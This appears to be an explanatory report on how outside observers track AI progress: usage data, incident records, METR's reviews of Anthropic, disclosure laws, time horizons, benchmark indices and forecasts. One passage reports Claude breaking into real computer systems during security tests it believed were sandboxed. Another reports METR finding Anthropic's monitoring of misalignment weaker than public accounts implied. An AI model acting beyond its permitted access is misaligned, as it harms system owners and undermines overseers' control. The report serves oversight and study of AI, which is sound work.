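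Records of actual use avoid this problem but have others. Epoch AI obtained ChatGPT histories from 5,000 Americans, covering December 2022 to December 2025, and published the data in October 2026. The sample included only people who had used ChatGPT in 2026 and agreed to share their histories. Someone who tried it in 2023 and gave up would be missing, so the data is a poor guide to how many people lose interest.

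Companies have far larger records. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with its programming tool, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Outsiders could not have assembled this material and cannot check it. It also leaves out people who use only competitors' tools.

How much firms gain from AI is harder to establish than how much they use it. A May 2026 survey by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, found that the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools but said the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times (METR 2026). METR gave reasons to doubt even the lower figures, and its own 2025 trial had shown that such self-reports can be wrong. Experienced programmers in that trial took 19 percent longer with AI tools but afterwards believed they had been about 20 percent faster.

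### AI's share of scientific output

Epoch estimates AI's role in science by counting the papers whose authors acknowledge using it. For mathematics, it has AI models read the full text of every preprint (a paper posted before peer review) that mentions AI and classify how AI was used. In October 2026 it reported that authors acknowledged using a language model in 17 percent of biology preprints, and specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in slightly more.

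The data arrive soon after a preprint appears, but the research behind it may be a year old. The count also depends on scientists' honesty and on what they customarily disclose. If journals start to demand disclosure, the share will rise even if scientists work as before. An author who used a model to correct the English counts the same as one who used it to find the main result, unless someone sorts the acknowledgements by type. The 17 percent is therefore some evidence of how common AI is in biology, but almost no evidence of how many discoveries depend on it.

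### Incidents

Scouts learn of accidents and misuse from the press, company announcements and surveys of possible victims. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that turns news articles into a public database of AI incidents and hazards, with summaries written by AI. The monitor is quick, but its coverage depends on what journalists choose to report. The database has an entry for the story about hard drives in Malaysia, though no AI system had malfunctioned. A rise in entries may mean that AI is causing more harm, or that newspapers are writing more about it.

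Company announcements contain details that no newspaper could find, but they can be very late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, it noticed a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The public heard of the fourth case in September, eight months after it happened.

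In this case, an outsider's request helped uncover an incident before the outsider had read anything. The case also shows that if a company has not yet looked in the right place, an absence of reports is weak evidence that no incidents occurred.

Surveys of victims don't depend on companies choosing to disclose. Epoch and Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase since the launch of Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. This is some evidence against the worst fears. But such a poll can miss a small increase, people don't always know they've been hacked, and attacks on companies or governments may not affect the people surveyed.

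### Access to unreleased models

Companies use new models internally before they sell them, and never sell some of them, so public models alone can give a different picture of overall progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady pace with a single jump when its Mythos model appeared. With the internal models added, the pace itself appears to have increased.

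Outsiders can learn about these models only through access, meaning that a developer lets them see or test more than any customer can. Without it, they have to rely on the figures the company chooses to publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It warned that the figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity, because it measured the quantity of code and not its quality.

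Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to use the published number to work out the real gain. He argued that if a line of code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The argument depends on the quality of the code, which only someone inside Anthropic could examine.

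### METR's reviews of Anthropic

What scouts can see depends heavily on their terms of access, as METR's work with Anthropic during 2026 shows. Anthropic argues in published reports that the risk from its models is low, and METR reviews parts of those reports. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the company's report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests.

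The next review, in October, covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

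Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards. They thought the report was far from good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that the public could not read also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A scout who had only the public version would have formed too favourable an impression.

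The third piece of work went much further. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and data on compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

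In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4.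 To explain the lower number, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR then asked how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another described trying many more ideas because AI had made each one quicker to set up. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR gave these polls little weight, since a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for the results. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

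Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but called the details commercially sensitive. METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

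Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If the hidden material shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could make the whole industry move faster, which is what worries many of the people asking to see it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

The public evidence alone is compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling. METR's estimate of about a doubling therefore depends heavily on its judgment of evidence that others cannot see, and its estimate of AI's share depends on that judgment even more. The judgment deserves some trust, partly because METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another team might have preferred a different one. *AI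 is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, although Cotra had not seen the unredacted version despite working at METR. Within five days, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had moved its forecasts earlier because of the assessment.

Access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledged that AI had considerably sped up the company's research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it suggested that the speed-up was further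 below two than Anthropic had reason to believe.

This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold by then.

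METR called its access to Anthropic's research data unprecedented, so scouts have no equally detailed outside figure for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Being more open puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, because its problems are the ones outsiders can describe.

### Disclosure required by law

A company can end voluntary access whenever it likes, but laws in California and the European Union now require some disclosure from every large developer they cover. Laws in New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027.

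California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to release a report with each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as the secret allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. METR had to negotiate for a similar right to describe redactions. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers to the authorities.

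The most useful part of SB 53 concerns models that outsiders cannot use. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The summaries and reports the office receives are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary of incidents that does not identify the companies, so outside scouts may read about an incident a year after officials there do. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, so the break-ins during Anthropic's tests would probably not have qualified.

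New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar frameworks and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Developers will send the reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish its own report each year. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Developers cannot refuse these audits, although they can refuse a request from METR. How much the audits help outside scouts will depend on how much of each one they can read.

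The EU's rules for general-purpose models, part of its AI Act, give the most power to government. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documents ready for the European Commission's AI Office. Developers of the most capable models, identified mainly by training compute, must also notify the Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test models itself and fine developers that refuse. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so little of this information will reach a newsletter or a nonprofit unless the AI Office hires it to help. The duties also apply mainly to models on the European market, so California is better placed to learn about models that a company keeps for itself.

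Outsiders can learn more through securities law, though it wasn't written with AI in mind. A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to disclose important risks in a public document, which scouts, officials and competitors can all read at the same time. Investors can sue if the document misleads them. Cotra reports that in early November 2026, days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in such a filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

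## How scattered test results become measures of progress

Test scores are the quickest public evidence of what AI can do, but they are hard to combine. Most benchmarks cover a single skill and saturate within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of tests that are too hard or too easy to distinguish between models. OpenAI's GPT-2 was far more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. And nobody can compare two models directly unless someone has run both on the same test.

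To tell a minister how fast AI has improved since 2020, a scout needs a scale that outlasts any one benchmark and, ideally, covers several fields. METR measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete take people, Epoch AI combines many scores into one index, and the OECD describes levels of ability in words.

### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is now a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policy readers.

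METR starts by timing people on tasks it has written in software engineering and AI research, such as training a program to sort data into categories. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer. The first set had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded it to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four engineers typically attempted each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had too few valid times and used an expert's figure instead.

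METR then runs each AI model several times on the same tasks, without human help, and scores each attempt on whether it succeeded, not on how long it took.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If *p*(*t*) is the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes people *t* minutes, METR assumes that

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and the formula gives exactly one half. Because of the logarithms, lengthening a task from one minute to two has the same effect on the odds of success as lengthening it from one hour to two. A computer finds the values of *h* and *b* that best fit the model's results.

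For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so *h* is 289. A 30-minute task is about 3.27 doublings shorter than that. Multiplying 3.27 by an illustrative *b* of 0.6 gives 1.96, which the formula turns into a success rate of about 88 percent. On the same curve, the success rate is 80 percent for a task of about 58 minutes and 98 percent for one of about three minutes. An official who wants to hand work to a model therefore has to decide how much failure is tolerable before the horizon is useful.

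At its 50 percent horizon, a model can reliably do some tasks and reliably fails at others, so a second attempt can't be counted on to fix a failure. Nguyen and Fithian examined cases where METR ran one model repeatedly on one task. In 83 percent of them, the runs all succeeded or all failed, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60 percent if each run were independent.

METR's original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A doubling time of *d* months multiplies the horizon by 2 to the power of 12/*d* in a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that a seven-month doubling time multiplies it by about 3.3 a year. The most recent estimate, a doubling time of 3.6 months, multiplies it by about 10. Over two years, the horizon would grow roughly 11-fold at the slower rate and 100-fold at the faster one.

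### The uncertainty around each horizon

In January 2026 METR published a note by one of the paper's main authors on the limits of the horizon estimates. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR calculates such intervals by drawing many random samples from its tasks and refitting the curve to each. The interval was so wide because the suite had few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since a sample of easy tasks raises every model's estimate, but the author still thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10 or 20 percent ahead of the last one.

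The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. When METR repeated the exercise in other fields, it found fairly similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio held for Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon for such work would be three to seven minutes. In some collections of tasks, a task's length does not seem to predict whether a model will succeed. In SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but it did not correlate with a model's success. The author could not explain why.

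Many public services need a system that almost never fails, but METR can say little about reliability at that level. It has 228 tasks in total. According to the note, measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with well under 1 percent of them faulty.

### Witkin's critique and the replies

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further and argues that the chart can't be fixed. Witkin thinks METR's tasks are too tidy because a program scores them, no other people or AI agents interfere, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. METR itself rated the longer tasks for "messiness", and no model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

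His more original objection is to the people METR timed. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional contacts and ended up with about three successful times per task. It paid them by the hour with bonuses for speed, but the largest bonuses went only to the fastest person on each task, so a typical participant could still earn more by working slowly. The most damaging evidence comes from METR's own paper, which reports that the staff who maintained METR's code solved problems from it 5 to 18 times faster than the engineers METR had hired. A task that METR rates at five hours might therefore take an engineer who already knows the code between 17 minutes and an hour.

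METR had not commented on the critique when it appeared, but it had already argued in its paper that the trend would hold even if every measurement were wrong by a factor of ten. According to the January note, METR's tasks also span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even errors that grow with length would hardly change the doubling time. Witkin counters that expertise may save little time on a short task and a great deal on a long one. If so, using better-chosen people would reduce the measured times most for long tasks, and the true trend would be slower.

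As a rough calculation, suppose that METR's human times were correct for its shortest tasks and 18 times too long for its longest, with the error growing steadily in between. Growth by a factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings, and the error would account for 4.2 of them. The doubling time would then rise from seven months to about ten. AI would still be improving quickly, but the best model's horizon would fall from days to hours. Witkin's point about the human times is therefore a strong reason to distrust any particular model's horizon, but a much weaker reason to distrust the trend.

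A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, which METR had not done. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent.

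ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced a bias by giving harder tasks to stronger engineers. The January note raises a similar concern, that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have only estimated times.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that, among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI than the shorter ones. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains look the same size on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

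### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee doubted that colleagues could write software tasks hard enough to measure AI agents through the end of the year. Agents had already done some well-specified jobs, such as writing a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months. The last new model added to the original chart was Claude Mythos, in May.

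METR answered on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR could only estimate how long people would need for the long tasks it added, so earlier doubts about its longest tasks apply even more strongly to this result.

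The update also tested the models on work that calls for judgment, and they did badly. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is rewarded for those that succeed. This works best when a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. A program can check whether code runs, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was good.

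Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, warns against reading too much into such results, because a model can be worse at some tasks than others and still be improving at them quickly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. His examples include a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. METR's result for the test designs comes from a single round, so it can't show how quickly models are improving. If METR gives later models the same assignment and its researchers still find nothing useful, Todd's view will be harder to defend.

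### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index drops the human times, which lets it use almost anyone's benchmark. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D*, and a number *a* that sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

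This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, with the benchmark's difficulty in place of human time. A model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the difficulty. Nobody knows *C*, *D* or *a* in advance, so a computer estimates them together by finding the values that best reproduce the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The models need not all have taken the same tests. If one took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B help place all three tests and both models on one scale.

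The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its *a* to 1. GPT-4's ability is then 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 percent. The gap looks small because the test is easy. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with *D* = 2.5 and *a* = 4, the two models would score about 3 and 65 percent.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, explains that Epoch rescaled the numbers for the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A model with 170 points would be as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 is ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

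The results are surprisingly consistent for such a simple method. Ability at the frontier rose in nearly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, although the formula contains no dates. The estimates also explained 85 percent of the variation in METR's time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale. *Messier* (2026) fitted a similar formula to a separate collection of results and ranked 74 models in much the same order. This agreement supports the ranking, but it is weaker evidence that METR's or Epoch's measure captures ability at work, since both rely on tasks that are easy to score.

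Ho and colleagues admit that no single number can really describe a model. Some of Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's did the reverse. The choice of benchmarks can therefore determine which model ranks first. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task length from models' results, put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch ranked Gemini 3 Pro first. *BRIDGE* suggests that the choice of benchmarks probably explains the difference. Google DeepMind funded Ho and colleagues' work and employs two of the five co-authors. The code is public, so a reader who suspects bias can change the benchmarks and rerun the calculation.

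*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a deeper objection that applies to nearly every chart of AI progress. It argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. For some tasks, such as scientific breakthroughs, going from no successes to a few would matter more than every later improvement. If Lewis is right, nobody can tell from an index alone whether progress is speeding up, because a steeper line may only mean that the points have become easier to earn.

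Time horizons partly address Lewis's objection, since an hour of human work is the same unit everywhere on the chart. But the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found shows that equal steps in human time can be unequal steps for AI.

### The OECD's capability indicators

An education minister can learn very little from an index score of 155. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* sets out an alternative that compares AI with people on nine scales, including language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity and vision. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved, such as searching for keywords, at level 1 to the full human ability at level 5.

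About 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years, and 25 others reviewed them in late 2024. Experts rate AI by the highest level at which the best systems perform reliably. They use good benchmarks where these exist and otherwise rely on their own judgment, as they do for social interaction and creativity.

The level descriptions are concrete enough for an official to use. In social interaction, a level 4 system could attract a waiter's attention or decide when to interrupt a group. The OECD placed GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, at level 2 because it had no body or sense of identity and was poor at reading social cues. In language, it placed the best models at about level 3 because they had broad knowledge but reasoned poorly and could not keep learning after training. In problem solving, language models could interpret problems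 stated in everyday words, a level 3 skill, but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle.

This last rating shows how quickly such descriptions become outdated. The experts settled their ratings in November 2024, and since then AI has solved research problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026. But regular updates would not fully solve the problem, because each level combines several abilities. Level 4 in language requires continuous learning and support for languages with little written material, so a model could become far better at reasoning and stay at level 3 because it lacked those abilities.

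The scales also differ in whether they compare AI with average people or with experts, so a 3 on one does not mean the same as a 3 on another.

| | Time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index | OECD indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Hours of skilled human work | Points, with GPT-5 at 150 | Five levels on each of nine scales |
| Evidence | METR's own tasks, mostly software | Scores on dozens of benchmarks | Benchmarks, examples and expert judgment |
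| Most useful for | The speed of progress on software tasks | Ranking models that took different tests | Explaining to non-specialists what AI lacks |
| Hides | Weakness at other kinds of work | A model's uneven strengths | Improvement within a level |

Suppose a developer releases a model that writes code much better than the last one but is no better with images. Its time horizon would jump, its index score would rise less, and the OECD's rating for vision would not change. A scout who reports only the time horizon would lead a minister for industry to overestimate what the model could do in a factory.

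### Benchmarks and work inside companies

None of these scales directly measures how much useful work AI does. Even the two models at the top of Epoch's index fell short on its staff's own tasks, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

OpenAI published more detailed evidence from its own research in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The paper estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success in October ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

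A success rate just under half puts the 50 percent horizon for this work at a few hours at most. METR's latest estimate for its own tasks is about 40 hours, so AI's horizon seems to be at least 10 times shorter on the tasks that OpenAI's staff hand over to it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at a success rate of 80 percent and finds a wider gap. He converted models' scores on Epoch's index into time horizons and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

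The ratios of 133 and 177 are misleading measures of how far benchmarks exaggerate. They are about four times the ratios for matching models, which are 33 and 41, so much of the difference comes from comparing the companies' figures with a stronger model. The converted horizons are also extrapolated from index scores rather than measured by METR. Even with these caveats, the ratios for matching models are too large to ignore.

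Naam's post lists three objections from critics, including that Epoch's index may be a poor basis for the conversion and that Anthropic, which has published much less data of this kind, may be far ahead of both companies.

The third objection, that some of the tasks were impossible, seems the most serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do as described, or that depend on information they forgot to supply. If more than a fifth of requests were like this, even a perfect model would never reach 80 percent success, so its 80 percent horizon would be zero. METR's January note warns of the same problem with faulty tasks and 99 percent horizons. Impossible tasks would distort a 50 percent horizon much less, so the gap of at least 10 times is a better guide than Naam's larger figures.

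Naam also concludes that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than forecasts assumed. OpenAI's figures for tasks of two to four hours don't clearly support this. On METR's curve with the illustrative slope of 0.6, a rise from 23 to 46 percent in seven months means the time horizon doubled about every four months, close to METR's trend. The true slope for OpenAI's work is unknown, and researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. But benchmarks could well overstate what AI can do today and still show roughly how fast it is improving.

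### Benchmark audits and Goodhart's law

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, contained errors. In virology, 57 percent of the questions examined had errors. A perfect model would therefore score several points below 100 percent, and a model that scored much closer to 100 would have learned some of the wrong answers.

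Other audits look for leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote about a thousand new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, a widely used set of school problems, and gave both sets to the same models. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little or no drop. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 task families in METR's main collection and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. This doesn't prove that any model had memorised those solutions, but METR's horizons would be easier to trust if someone repeated Zhang's experiment on its tasks.

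A test can lose its value even if its questions are fair and its answers are secret. Thompson applies Goodhart's law to METR's chart. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. In its January note, METR explains how this happens in AI. Any task that a program can grade can also serve as a training exercise, and developers train their models on large numbers of such exercises. To write an automatically graded test that does not overstate the models' abilities, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones developers use for training, but the developers have far more money.

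A developer can also raise a score by choosing what to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that, before releasing Llama 4, Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The site let companies withhold the results they didn't like. If 27 equally good versions each received a score with some random error, the best score would typically be about two standard deviations of that error above the true value.

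A rising score is still informative despite Goodhart's law. A company that trains a model on thousands of programming exercises usually gets a model that programs better, much as a student who practises past papers learns some of the subject. But the score overstates the gain. How much depends on how closely the exercises resemble the test, and outsiders rarely know what a developer trained on. Scouts can reduce the overstatement by keeping tasks secret and replacing them often, though this is expensive when each new task takes several skilled people days of work.

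*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to keep an old test useful. When several models all score near 100 percent, researchers would compare transcripts of those models' attempts with transcripts from models whose ability they already know. Two models may both reach the right answer, one directly and the other after making and correcting a dozen mistakes. Developers could train models to do well on this measure too if buyers and officials started to rely on it.

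## How scouts turn trends into forecasts and warnings

A law or budget has to suit the AI models that will exist when it takes effect, so officials need more than test scores for today's models. Illinois's audits of large AI developers, for example, don't begin until 2028. If METR's time horizons keep growing as they have, plans based on today's models will be out of date by then. A scout therefore has to say what AI will probably be able to do by a given date, and how sure anyone can be. The level of certainty matters because a minister might pay for a cheap safeguard against a danger that has a one-in-ten chance of occurring, but would want the danger to be much more likely before redesigning the school curriculum around it.

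### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to assume that a measure will keep growing at its recent rate and calculate when it will reach a level that matters. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which forecasts advanced AI, applied this method to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It estimated when uplift would reach the level of an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding.

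An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates only the part above 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder, put current uplift at 2, estimated that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and set the automated coder's level at 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months each, they take about 21 months, roughly from the summer of 2026 to the spring of 2028.

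The forecast date depends far more on the starting uplift than on the target. Setting the target at 32, as the group's full model implies for an automated coder, moves the date by less than four months. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives 44 months. Starting from 4, the average in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, it gives 13.

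The doubling time is also uncertain. It is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the earlier survey covered only heavy users of Claude Code, and the two figures are different kinds of average. METR's 2025 trial also showed that programmers can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

The group extended two other trends, METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this as some reason for confidence. The same few people chose the inputs for all three, which weakens that reason, and the group concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

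### Polling experts

Some events have no trend to extend, so scouts ask people who know the subject. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, is a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its panellists include computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They give probabilities or ranges and can explain their reasons.

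LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems. The median expert gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 20 percent by 2030. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter putting the chance at 50 percent or more and another quarter at 10 percent or less. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems.

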